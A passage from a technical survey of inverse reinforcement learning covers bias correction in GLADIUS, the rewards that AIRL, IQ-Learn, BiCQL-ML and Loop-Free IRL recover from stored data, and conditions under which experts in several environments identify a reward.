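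$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=(\text{Bellman error})^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V_Q(s')\,|\,s,a\big).$$

(Kang and colleagues write $\beta$ for the discount factor $\gamma$.) The extra term doesn't shrink as the log grows. Because it also depends on $Q$, minimising the squared temporal-difference error favours value functions that vary too little between possible next states. Drawing two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, since the product of their errors has the right mean. The bias is called double-sampling bias because this solution needs two samples.

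The bias can be large. Suppose we know the running costs in the bus example, 1.08 and 2.55, and want to infer the replacement costs, so "keep" is now the anchor. The next value after keeping a fresh engine is $-16.97$ or $-18.58$ with equal probability, so even at the correct answer the temporal-difference errors are ±0.72 and their mean square is 0.52. Moving the two values closer together lowers this mean square.

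If we hold the choice probabilities at their observed values and minimise the average squared error over all "keep" decisions, the gap between the two values is 0.53 instead of 1.61. The inferred replacement costs are 3.71 for a fresh engine and 2.64 for a worn one, when both should be 4, and these errors would remain even with an unlimited log.

Kang and colleagues remove the bias by estimating the variance and subtracting it. A variance is the smallest mean squared error that a constant prediction can achieve, so

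$$(\text{Bellman error})^2=\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]-\gamma^2\min_{\zeta}\mathbb{E}\big[(V_Q(s')-\zeta)^2\,|\,s,a\big].$$

The best $\zeta$ is the expected next value. The paper's algorithm, GLADIUS, represents it by a second function $\zeta(s,a)$ and alternates between updating $\zeta$ to better predict $V_Q(s')$ and updating $Q$ to improve the corrected objective. In the example, $\zeta$ for keeping a fresh engine would settle at $-17.78$, and the subtraction would remove exactly the 0.52. The two learned functions then give the reward without a transition model, as $\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\gamma\hat\zeta(s,a)$.

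GenPQR doesn't need this correction. Its targets come from the previous $\hat Q$ and stay fixed during each regression, so fitting the new function can't lower the loss by making the targets less variable.

### How well does the corrected method work?

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated bus problem with mileages from 1 to 20. Keeping an engine costs 1 per unit of mileage, and replacing it costs 5. If the engine is kept, its mileage rises by one to four units with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.95, and each bus runs for 100 periods. They compared the methods by the mean percentage error of the inferred reward on held-out decisions, averaged over 20 repetitions.

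With 1,000 buses, the error was 0.52 per cent for GLADIUS and 0.71 per cent for Rust's nested algorithm, even though Rust's algorithm received the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the cost. With 5,000 buses, the errors were 0.12 and 0.40 per cent. It is surprising that a small neural network beat a correctly specified maximum-likelihood method, but the results by mileage help explain it. About 70 per cent of the "keep" decisions occurred at mileage 1, where GLADIUS inferred the reward almost exactly and Rust's method was off by 1.2 per cent.

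The order reverses at mileages with little data. At mileage 10, which never occurred in the held-out decisions, GLADIUS was off by 6.4 per cent and Rust's method was still off by 1.2 per cent. These mileages matter for predicting what the manager would do if engines became expensive and he kept them longer.

The basic bus problem is also a weak test of the bias correction. If "replace" is the anchor action, as in Kang's account, the next mileage is always 1, so the variance is zero and there is no bias to correct.

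A harder version adds random variables that affect neither the costs nor the mileage, and the learner is not told that they are irrelevant. An imperfect value function can vary with this noise, so the variance term matters even after a replacement. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2 per cent with two such variables to 6.1 with 20 and 11.4 with 100. SAmQ, which groups similar states, had errors of 1.8 per cent with two variables and 2.8 with five, compared with 1.2 and 2.5 for GLADIUS. Kang and colleagues report no SAmQ results for more than five variables. Behavioural cloning, which only fits the choice probabilities, had errors above 150 per cent throughout, as expected, because nothing in it fixes the level of the Q-values.

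Kang and colleagues also prove that GLADIUS converges to the global optimum, but the theorem doesn't cover these harder runs, so their low errors are an experimental finding. The theorem requires that small changes to the network's parameters can move its outputs independently at every state-action pair in the objective, which is impossible if there are fewer parameters than pairs. The network had two hidden layers of ten units, while the training data contained thousands of distinct states.

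## What do neural-network methods recover when they learn from stored data?

Most neural-network methods don't use an anchor action, so something else has to select one reward from the equivalent ones, and it is often a minor detail of the algorithm. Roboticists developed many of these methods for continuous actions, such as joint torques. They started from the two-loop method, which needs new paths from the learner every time the reward changes, and much of the field's history consists of attempts to replace those paths with existing data.

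### Reweighting stored paths

Boularias, Kober and Peters made an early attempt in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Among all distributions over paths whose average features match the expert's, they chose the one closest to the paths of a baseline policy $\pi_0$. In this distribution, the probability of a path $\tau$ is its baseline probability times $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(\tau))$, up to a constant, where $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the path. If the stored paths came from some other policy $b$, we can still compute averages by giving each path the weight

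$$w(\tau)\propto\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(\tau)\big)\prod_t\frac{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}{b(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and the method needs no model. It can run offline if we know $b$.

As paths get longer, a few of them carry nearly all the weight. Suppose $b$ chose between two actions at random at every step, and the distribution we need picks one of them 80% of the time. After 20 steps, 1,000 stored paths give about as much information as two paths drawn from that distribution. Kang notes that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with the horizon.

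The formula also makes paths with lucky outcomes more probable, as if the agent had chosen those outcomes. For example, suppose a soft-optimal agent can choose a safe action with reward 0 or a gamble with reward 2 or −2, each equally likely. It chooses each action half the time. The formula gives the safe action a weight of 1 and the gamble a weight of 3.76, the average of $e^2$ and $e^{-2}$, so it predicts that the agent gambles 79 per cent of the time.

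### What does an adversarial method find at its optimum?

Fu, Luo and Levine replaced the weights with a classifier in 2018, in a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). The classifier, or discriminator, sees transitions from the expert and from the learner and estimates the probability $D$ that a transition came from the expert. It has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a|s)\,e^{-f(s,a,s')}},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

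Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. The network $g$ is meant to learn the reward, and $h$ to absorb any potential-based shaping. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy, whose reward is the classifier's log-odds, $\log D-\log(1-D)$. Four steps show what $f$ becomes.

1. From the definition of $D$, the log-odds equal $f(s,a,s')-\log\pi(a|s)$.
2. The best possible classifier has log-odds equal to the log of the ratio between the expert's and the learner's frequencies for that transition.
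3. The policy earns more for transitions that look like the expert's. Once it behaves exactly like the expert, the two frequencies are equal, so $D=\tfrac12$ and the log-odds are zero.
4. Therefore $f(s,a,s')=\log\pi_E(a|s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy.

For a soft-optimal expert, $\log\pi_E(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is the advantage of the action and compares it with the other actions available in the same state. The advantage doesn't separate the immediate reward from the value of what comes later. Fitting an ordinary classifier to the expert's choices could give the same values.

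So any information about the reward must come from splitting $f$ into $g$ and $h$. In the earlier two-state world, where the expert chooses "move" in A and "stay" in B 80 per cent of the time, this split gives the same equations as the search for a state-only reward, with $h$ in place of $v$. So $g$ is the reward in the middle row of the earlier table, −1.61 in A and −0.07 in B. But AIRL would return the same $g$ if the expert's true reward were the one in either of the other two rows, because all three rewards produce the same policy.

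Kang proves that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant under four conditions, and shows what goes wrong without each of them:

- **The reward depends only on the state.** If $g$ can depend on the action, we can choose any $h$ and adjust $g$ to fit.
- **The dynamics are deterministic.** With random transitions, $f$ varies with the next state that happens to occur, but $\log\pi_E(a|s)$ doesn't, so the two generally can't be equal.
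- **The transition graph is connected and covered.** All the states must be linked, as in the earlier condition for a unique state-only reward, and every state must occur as a next state. Otherwise $h$ can take a different constant in each disconnected group.
- **Training reaches the exact optimum.** Before that, $f$ partly reflects the learner's current policy.

The intensive care unit violates at least the second condition, since patients with the same recorded signs respond differently to the same dose. Replacing $h(s')$ with its average over next states removes the mismatch, but the answer is unique only if the actions also have sufficiently different effects on the distribution of next states.

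Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different test of the environment. They require $\mathbf P-I$ to have rank one less than the number of states, where $\mathbf P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the expert's behaviour identifies the reward. If each state has only one available action, which moves the agent round a circle of states, the matrix passes the test, but the agent has no choices, so its behaviour fits every reward.

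Their counterexample to the linking condition is more useful. From one state, the agent can reach any of three states, so all three are linked. If the agent chooses which one it reaches, the linking condition still works. If chance decides, regardless of what the agent does, the three states remain linked but we can't learn anything from the agent's behaviour.

### Storing the learner's own experience

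AIRL needs fresh data after every policy update. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) reduces this need with a replay buffer, which stores all the transitions the learner has produced so far. Both the classifier and the policy train on samples from the buffer. The policy learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that fits a Q-function to stored transitions and adds an entropy bonus. The buffer lets the method learn more from each transition, but the learner still acts in the environment throughout training, so the method isn't offline.

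Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, started from the difference between the distributions of state-action pairs that the learner and the expert visit, $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$. They rewrote this difference using the buffer's distribution $\rho_R$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\left[\log\frac{\rho_R}{\rho_E}\right]+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_R).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are equal. The right-hand side still contains averages over the learner's paths. Hoshino and colleagues replaced the last term with an upper bound and expressed the result through a Q-function, so that the terms along each path cancel in pairs. This leaves the Q-value at the start and an average over the buffer. The objective is therefore fully off-policy, but the algorithm keeps adding to the buffer, for a million steps in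 the main experiments. With one demonstration of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the algorithm scored 7,417 after those steps, compared with 1,991 for AIRL and 6,992 for the expert.

The buffer changes what the classifier learns. Its log-odds now compare the expert with a mixture of old and new policies, while the formula for $D$ still contains only the current one. At the classifier's optimum,

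$$f=\log\pi(a|s)+\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_R(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the learner in the two-state world already matches the expert, but half of the buffer comes from an early policy that chose at random. If both policies visited A equally often, 65 per cent of the buffer's actions in A are "move", and $f$ differs by 2.15 between the two actions, although the expert's true log-odds are 1.39. The reward exaggerates the expert's preference until the old data leave the buffer or become a negligible share of it.

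Zhang and colleagues object to SAC for another reason. They derive that it leaves an extra term in the recovered reward,

$$\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a'|s')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. This term depends on the policy and therefore on the old environment, so they recommend recovering the reward with an on-policy algorithm and using SAC only to train a new policy afterwards. But they assume that the expert maximises reward alone while the learner also earns an entropy bonus. If the expert is soft-optimal with the same $\alpha$, the term cancels. The problem they found is a wrong behavioural model, which on-policy data wouldn't cure.

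### One Q-function instead of two opponents

Garg and colleagues removed the contest between classifier and policy in 2021. Their method, IQ-Learn, trains one network for $Q$. Any $Q$ defines both a soft-optimal policy and a reward that makes this policy optimal:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')\,|\,s,a].$$

As before, $V_Q$ is the soft-optimal value computed from $Q$. IQ-Learn then maximises

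$$\mathbb{E}_E[r_Q(s,a)]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s_0)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_E[\psi(r_Q(s,a))],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the expert's discounted state-action visits and $\psi$ penalises large rewards, for example $\psi(x)=x^2/4$. This needs only expert transitions and starting states, so the method can run offline. (It also has an online version.)

The value terms again cancel along the expert's path, so the first two terms reduce to $\mathbb{E}_E[\log\pi_Q(a|s)]$, the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. By itself this is behavioural cloning, which can't distinguish equivalent rewards. Kang points out that only the penalty selects one of them.

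In the two-state world, suppose that $\psi(x)=x^2/4$, $\lambda$ is very small, and the expert starts in A 20 per cent of the time, which is also its long-run frequency there. The method then selects rewards of −0.40 for moving from A, −1.16 for staying there, 0.29 for staying in B and −0.47 for leaving B. If the way out of A then closes, under this reward the agent would still choose "move" 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80, 50 and 0.05 per cent under the three equivalent rewards in the earlier table. Nothing in the expert's behaviour supports 68 per cent over the other figures. It results from penalising squared rewards, weighted by how often the expert visits each state.

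Unknown dynamics add an error, because $r_Q$ contains an average over next states and a log usually records only one. In the bus example, keeping a fresh engine costs 1.08 a month. If we put a single observed next state into the formula, the cost appears to be 1.80 when the engine stays fresh and 0.35 when it wears out. The average is right, but each figure also depends on whether the engine happened to wear out that month. Squaring these figures inside the penalty also introduces the double-sampling bias.

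Errors in the value function matter more when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a steady reward of 1 gives a value of 100, so a one per cent error in the next state's value is about as large as the reward, though a matching error in $Q(s,a)$ can cancel it.

### Replacing the environment with a model

Zeng and colleagues returned to the two-loop method in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023). They first fitted a transition model to a stored dataset wider than the expert demonstrations. For each guess at the reward, the inner loop found a soft-optimal policy in this model, and the outer loop changed the reward to make the expert's demonstrated actions more likely. The method is fully offline because it generates the learner's paths only in the model.

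A policy can exploit a learned model's mistakes, so the inner loop penalises state-action pairs that the data cover poorly. Park (2025) writes this penalty in *BiCQL-ML* as a term $U(s,a)$ added to the reward, while Kang describes it as a penalty on the values.

In Park's version, the penalty $U$ can distort the inferred reward $r$. The method fits $r+U$ to the expert's choices, but $U$ did not influence those choices. Suppose the model is accurate for some rare dose, but the penalty for it is −2. If doctors give the dose anyway, a flexible reward network has to raise its reward by 2 to compensate. Anyone who later uses $r$ without the penalty will overestimate how much the doctors like rare doses.

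### BiCQL-ML

Park's own method does without a transition model and an explicit policy. It alternates between two steps on stored data. The first fits $Q$ to the current reward by conservative Q-learning, which minimises the Bellman error plus the penalty

$$\alpha\left(\log\sum_b\exp Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)\right),$$

averaged over the recorded actions. This lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data. The second step fits the reward to $Q(s,a)-\gamma V_Q(s')$ on the expert's transitions. Park presents the procedure as maximum likelihood, but notes that the likelihood has no gradient with respect to the reward while $Q$ is fixed, which is why the second step uses a regression.

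The information about the expert's preferences has to come from the conservative penalty. Without it, solving the first step exactly would give $Q-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q]=r$, and the second step would return the reward we started with. The expression in the penalty's brackets is exactly $-\log\pi_Q(a|s)$, so the penalty is behavioural cloning of the stored actions. If the dataset also contains other people's decisions, the penalty trains the policy to imitate those too. Data meant to show only how the world responds would then affect our estimate of what the expert wants.

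Park proves convergence to a unique reward by assuming that each round shrinks the difference between any two starting rewards. Two rewards that differ by 1 everywhere violate this assumption, because their Q-values differ by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the second step returns rewards that still differ by exactly 1. A round also leaves potential shaping unchanged, provided the regression averages correctly over next states. Which of the equivalent rewards the method returns therefore depends partly on the network's initial values.

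The experiments used four simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with one or ten expert demonstrations and 42 random seeds. Park trained a policy on each recovered reward with SAC and compared its returns with those of three imitation methods: behavioural cloning, DAC and ValueDICE. With one demonstration, BiCQL-ML had the highest returns on three of the robots, while ValueDICE was slightly better on HalfCheetah. With ten demonstrations, ValueDICE nearly matched BiCQL-ML on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Park reports these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. None of the three imitation methods is designed to recover a reward, so we can't tell from this comparison whether BiCQL-ML recovers better rewards than IQ-Learn or the method of Zeng and colleagues.

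### Loop-Free IRL

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, avoid alternation. They begin with a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by refining random noise step by step. To do this, it learns the direction in which an action becomes more typical of the expert, which is the gradient of $\log\pi_E(a|s)$ with respect to the action. Since $\log\pi_E=Q-V$ and $V$ doesn't depend on the action, this is also the gradient of $Q$.

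The method then has three stages:

1. Fit a Q-network whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy and which ranks expert actions above nearby alternatives by a set margin. Estimate $V$ from it.
2. Slopes in the action say nothing about the level of $Q$ in each state, so fit an offset $b(s)$. It minimises the squared reward implied by the Bellman equation, plus a small penalty on $b^2$, and sets the value to zero in absorbing states, where the task has ended.
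3. Compute the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ with the corrected functions and fit a network to it.

The second stage has the same gap as IQ-Learn and fills it in much the same way, by penalising large squared rewards. The zero value at the end of a task adds information, but only there.

Chen and colleagues call the method fully offline, and training does use only stored data. But besides the demonstrations, that data includes paths from a reference policy, which may choose actions uniformly at random. Random paths are easy to generate in a simulator, but collecting them in an intensive care unit would require giving patients random doses.

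The tests covered three mazes, a robot arm doing kitchen tasks, a robot hand turning a pen, and Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The eight competing methods included AIRL, IQ-Learn, ValueDICE and the offline method of Zeng and colleagues. Loop-Free IRL took 0.43 to 1.87 hours, including training the diffusion policy, which was 41 to 69 per cent less than the fastest competitor on each task.

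Chen and colleagues also compared the recovered rewards with the true ones. The average correlation was 0.77 for their method, 0.69 for the next best, 0.66 for AIRL, 0.53 for IQ-Learn and 0.47 for Zeng and colleagues' method.

The results depend on choices that can't be made from the demonstrations alone. In the smallest maze, a policy trained on the recovered reward succeeded 98 per cent of the time with a margin of 1, but 57 per cent with a margin of 0.5 and 61 per cent with a margin of 2. Chen and colleagues could tell which margin was best because they knew the true task. On a simulated swimmer, replacing the uniform reference policy with a Gaussian one lowered the return from 285 to 208, but the same change raised it from 3,414 to 3,868 on Hopper.

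| Method | Substitute for the learner's fresh paths | New data during training? | What selects one of the equivalent rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-entropy IRL | Reweighted stored paths | No | Choice of features |
| AIRL | None | Yes, after each policy update | State-only reward |
| Off-policy AIRL, OPIRL | Buffer of the learner's past transitions | Yes | State-only reward, if imposed |
| IQ-Learn | Expert transitions | Not in the offline version | Preference for small rewards |
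| Offline maximum likelihood | Paths in a learned model | No | Form of the reward network |
| BiCQL-ML | Stored transitions | No | Form and initial values of the networks |
| Loop-Free IRL | Demonstrations and paths from a reference policy | No | Preference for small rewards; zero value at the end |

### What does retraining test?

Park, like Chen and colleagues, judges recovered rewards mainly by training a new policy on them and scoring it in the original environment with the true reward. This detects rewards that lead to bad behaviour, but it gives equivalent rewards the same score because they lead to the same behaviour. In the two-state world, the rewards in the first and last rows of the earlier table have a correlation of −0.61 across the four state-action pairs, yet a soft-optimal learner trained on either would learn the same policy.

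Even $\log\pi_E$, the log-probability of the expert's actions, passes this test, because a soft-optimal learner that receives it as a reward will reproduce the expert exactly. We can estimate it by fitting a classifier to the demonstrations. A recovered reward should at least beat this baseline somewhere, and in the original environment it can do so only by correcting the classifier's errors. Neither paper reports comparing its recovered reward with this baseline.

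A low score is also ambiguous. In the largest maze, the reward from Loop-Free IRL had a correlation of 0.84 with the true one, slightly higher than in the smallest maze, but the new policy reached the goal only 31 per cent of the time. The remaining errors in the reward may matter more over long distances, or SAC may have trouble exploring a large maze under any reward. Training SAC on the true reward would help distinguish these explanations.

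Hoshino and colleagues tested learned rewards in a changed environment and compared them with the true reward. They learned a reward from a four-legged robot, Ant, then doubled the length of its legs and trained a new policy. Training on the true reward led to an average return of 5,419. OPIRL's reward led to 2,024, or 37 per cent of that, and AIRL's to −43. When they shortened two legs instead, the true reward led to 730 and OPIRL's to 622, or 85 per cent. In the ordinary Ant, the policy that OPIRL learned from one demonstration had scored 4,341, close to the expert's 4,875, but that score did not predict how well the reward would work after each change to the legs.

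## What extra observations would determine the reward?

Many different rewards can explain an agent's behaviour in one environment, so a reward that fits that behaviour can still fail when a robot's legs or a bus company's routes change. The agent's behaviour in a second environment is also consistent with many rewards, but usually a different set. If the agent has the same reward in both environments, that reward must belong to both sets, which may overlap very little.

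### Two policies for one reward

Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal policies for the same reward determine it up to a constant, provided the agents have different discount factors or face sufficiently different dynamics. Suppose two rewards each fit both policies. In one environment they can differ only by a shaping term built from some function $w$ of the state. In the other they can differ only by a shaping term built from some function $\tilde w$, with that environment's own discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ and transitions. Both terms describe the same difference, so for every state and action

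$$w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')|s,a]=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')|s,a].$$

Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if this equation forces $w$ or $\tilde w$ to be constant. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, which does not change any decision.

We can check the condition for the two-state world, where the agent can stay or move, with the same dynamics but two discount factors. Let $d=w(B)-w(A)$ and $\tilde d=\tilde w(B)-\tilde w(A)$. For "stay", the equation reads $(1-\gamma)w(A)=(1-\tilde\gamma)\tilde w(A)$ in A and has the same form in B. Subtracting one from the other gives

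$$(1-\gamma)\,d=(1-\tilde\gamma)\,\tilde d.$$

For "move" in A, it reads $w(A)-\gamma w(B)=\tilde w(A)-\tilde\gamma\tilde w(B)$. Subtracting this from the equation for "stay" in A gives

$$\gamma\,d=\tilde\gamma\,\tilde d.$$

Adding the two results gives $d=\tilde d$, so $(\gamma-\tilde\gamma)\,d=0$. Since the discount factors differ, $d=0$ and both functions are constant.

In the earlier example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 moved from A to B 80 per cent of the time, and we couldn't tell whether $v(B)$ was 0, 1.54 or 10. An agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5 would move 80 per cent of the time if $v(B)$ were 0, 68 per cent if it were 1.54, and 7 per cent if it were 10. Its log-odds of moving are $\log4-0.4\,v(B)$, so we can calculate $v(B)$ from how often it moves.

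Observing the agent under changed dynamics can also determine the reward. When the way out of A closed, we couldn't predict what the agent would do there, because each value of $v(B)$ implied a different choice. For the same reason, we could infer $v(B)$ from what it does there.

Cao and colleagues tested this numerically with ten states, five actions and a randomly generated reward. When they fitted a reward to just the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, it reproduced that policy almost exactly but was not the true reward. Fitting the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 as well reduced the error in the reward by an order of magnitude, and the remaining error came from the numerical optimisation.

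### How different do the environments have to be?

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, two soft-optimal experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

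$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\\vdots&\vdots\\I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

The rank is at most $2n-1$, because constant functions always solve the equation. In 100 draws of random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. For three environments, a similar matrix must have rank $3n-1$.

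But even a large change to the dynamics may not help identify the cost. When we added friction to the cart, every cost in its family gave the same new gain, so observing the cart with friction would rule out none of them. Changing how far velocity carries the cart would help distinguish them.

When only the discount factor changes, the test requires that, for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state in which the agent's choice of action affects the function's expected value at the next step. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition under which a single expert identifies a state-only reward.

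The condition fails if the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A bonus for every sunny day would not change the agent's behaviour in any environment, whatever the climate. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is then enough to identify the reward. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of behaviour as long as the agent still can't influence the weather.

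### Transfer without identification

Predicting behaviour in one new environment does not require fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that any reward consistent with two experts gives the right policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. This is again a condition on ranks.

In a test on a grid, wind pushed the agent around. The agent couldn't control the wind, so the reward wasn't identifiable. But after four experts, each acting under a different distribution of wind directions, further experts added nothing, and the recovered reward gave the right policy under new wind distributions.

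The other test used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states and two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when volatility rose to 0.6.

### Nearly identical environments

The rank test assumes that we know both policies exactly. With finite data, we may learn very little about the reward even from a pair of agents that passes. Suppose the second agent in the two-state world has a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5. The pair still passes, but the second agent's log-odds of moving are now $\log4-0.01\,v(B)$. To distinguish $v(B)=0$ from $v(B)=1.54$ by two standard errors, we would need about 100,000 observations of the second agent in A, compared with about 50 at a discount factor of 0.5.

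*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the recovered reward has the wrong sign. There are two states, a good one with a true reward of 1 and a bad one with a true reward of 0. Actions have no effect in the first environment, and in the second they matter only in the bad state, where one action raises the chance of staying there by a small amount $\beta$. The two environments together pass the rank test for any $\beta$ above zero. With $\beta=0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the expert picks that action 49.8 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward would pick it 50.2 per cent of the time.

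Now take a third environment where this action keeps the agent in the bad state for certain and the other leads to the good state for ever. A policy trained on the reversed reward chooses to remain in the bad state 96 per cent of the time. Its total, including the entropy bonus, is 11.4 instead of the optimal 16.2. (The paper's formula for this environment names the wrong state, but its reported loss of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

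Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In each of the two environments, the reward changes that can't be detected form a subspace. Both subspaces contain the constants, so the smallest principal angle between them is always zero. The next one, $\theta$, is positive exactly when the rank test succeeds. If both experts are nearly optimal for the recovered reward, their bound on the loss in any new environment is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. They also bound the loss for a reward learned from a single expert, which is small if the new environment is close enough to the old one.

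These bounds show which quantities matter but are far too loose to use for prediction. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound for two experts contains the factor $\exp\big(2R/(\tau(1-\gamma))\big)$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau$ the temperature. If $R=\tau$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this factor alone is about 485 million.

Unknown dynamics make this harder because each environment needs its own system data. Suppose two hospitals have patients who respond identically, and we estimate the transition probabilities separately for each. Sampling error will make the estimates differ, so they may pass the rank test even though the true probabilities fail it. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix to exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$ when every estimated matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the truth.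 With four actions and discount factors of at most 0.9, the threshold is at most about $2.5\epsilon$.

### Restricting the reward instead

We sometimes don't need a second environment if we know something about the form of the reward. Earlier examples were a state-only reward and a reward that stays the same at every step of a task with a known end. In the two-state world, a task of the second kind needs only two decisions. Suppose the agent in A moves 80 per cent of the time when it has two decisions left and 50 per cent when it has one. The log-odds then differ by $\log4$. With no terminal reward, only the discounted advantage of being in B for the last decision can cause this difference, so the advantage before discounting is $\log4/0.9=1.54$.

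Known features are a third kind of restriction. In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment. When Rolland and colleagues assumed this form, the behaviour of the same two experts, which had previously left much of the reward undetermined, was enough to determine all three weights exactly. The result depends on having the right features, just as Rust's conclusions depended on the form of the costs.

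A binding constraint hides information about an agent's reward, even if the observer knows the constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Without constraints, a soft-optimal agent takes the better action 88 per cent of the time. If a rule caps this at 75 per cent, the agent takes it exactly 75 per cent of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the rule infers that the rewards differ by $\log3\approx1.10$, while one who does can infer only that they differ by at least that much.

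With constraints, the possible rewards can differ by more than shaping terms. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the recovered rewards agree in all nearby environments and under every possible cap only if they equal the true reward up to a constant. They also give a rank condition under which known features achieve this. The condition requires that no combination of features be a shaping term, a constraint cost or a mixture of the two.

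### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can set the dynamics can choose informative ones. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that always takes the best action and has a state-only reward. Its behaviour in any single environment gives only inequalities that the reward must satisfy, but a well-chosen series of environments makes these very tight.

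If the experimenter can create any dynamics at all, the procedure is a tournament followed by a series of gambles:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. Keep the winners and repeat until one state is left, which has the highest reward. Find the lowest in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ or to the best with probability $1-\alpha$.
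3. Adjust $\alpha$ separately for each state, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent. The state's reward is then $1-\alpha$ on a scale from the worst state to the best.

One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The reward's scale and additive constant remain arbitrary, and no experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

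Real experimenters have fewer options. Amin and Singh's example is a psychologist who can put up walls in a mouse's maze but can't teleport the mouse. For this case they propose a greedy rule, which picks the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate reward functions. They simulated mazes of 100 cells, with a reward of 10 in one cell, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. The best result from a single maze had an error above 5 in at least one cell. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 for the greedy rule and 0.97 for the better of two random selections. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

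A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), made generalisation to new tasks the explicit goal. Both papers assume that the experimenter can see the agent's whole policy or long stretches of its behaviour. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead count individual demonstrations and ask which environment should supply the next one.

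Their criterion measures information by how strongly the expert's policy would respond to a change in the reward. For an environment $P$, this is the matrix $\mathcal H_P$ of second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the reward weights. If a change in some direction $u$ wouldn't affect the policy, then $u^\top\mathcal H_Pu=0$, and no number of demonstrations in $P$ can reveal it. Let $\mathcal H_k$ be the sum of these matrices over the $k$ demonstrations so far. The information gain of $P$ is

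$$g_k(P)=\max_u\frac{u^\top\mathcal H_P\,u}{u^\top\mathcal H_k\,u},$$

where $u$ ranges over the directions that at least one available environment can reveal. The learner requests its next demonstration in the environment with the largest gain. Because $\mathcal H_P$ depends on the unknown reward, the learner first takes the environments in turn until it has a usable estimate.

Villin and colleagues prove that after this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. In other environments, directions that none of the available environments reveals add an error that no demonstration can remove. The theorem also assumes known features and a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature.

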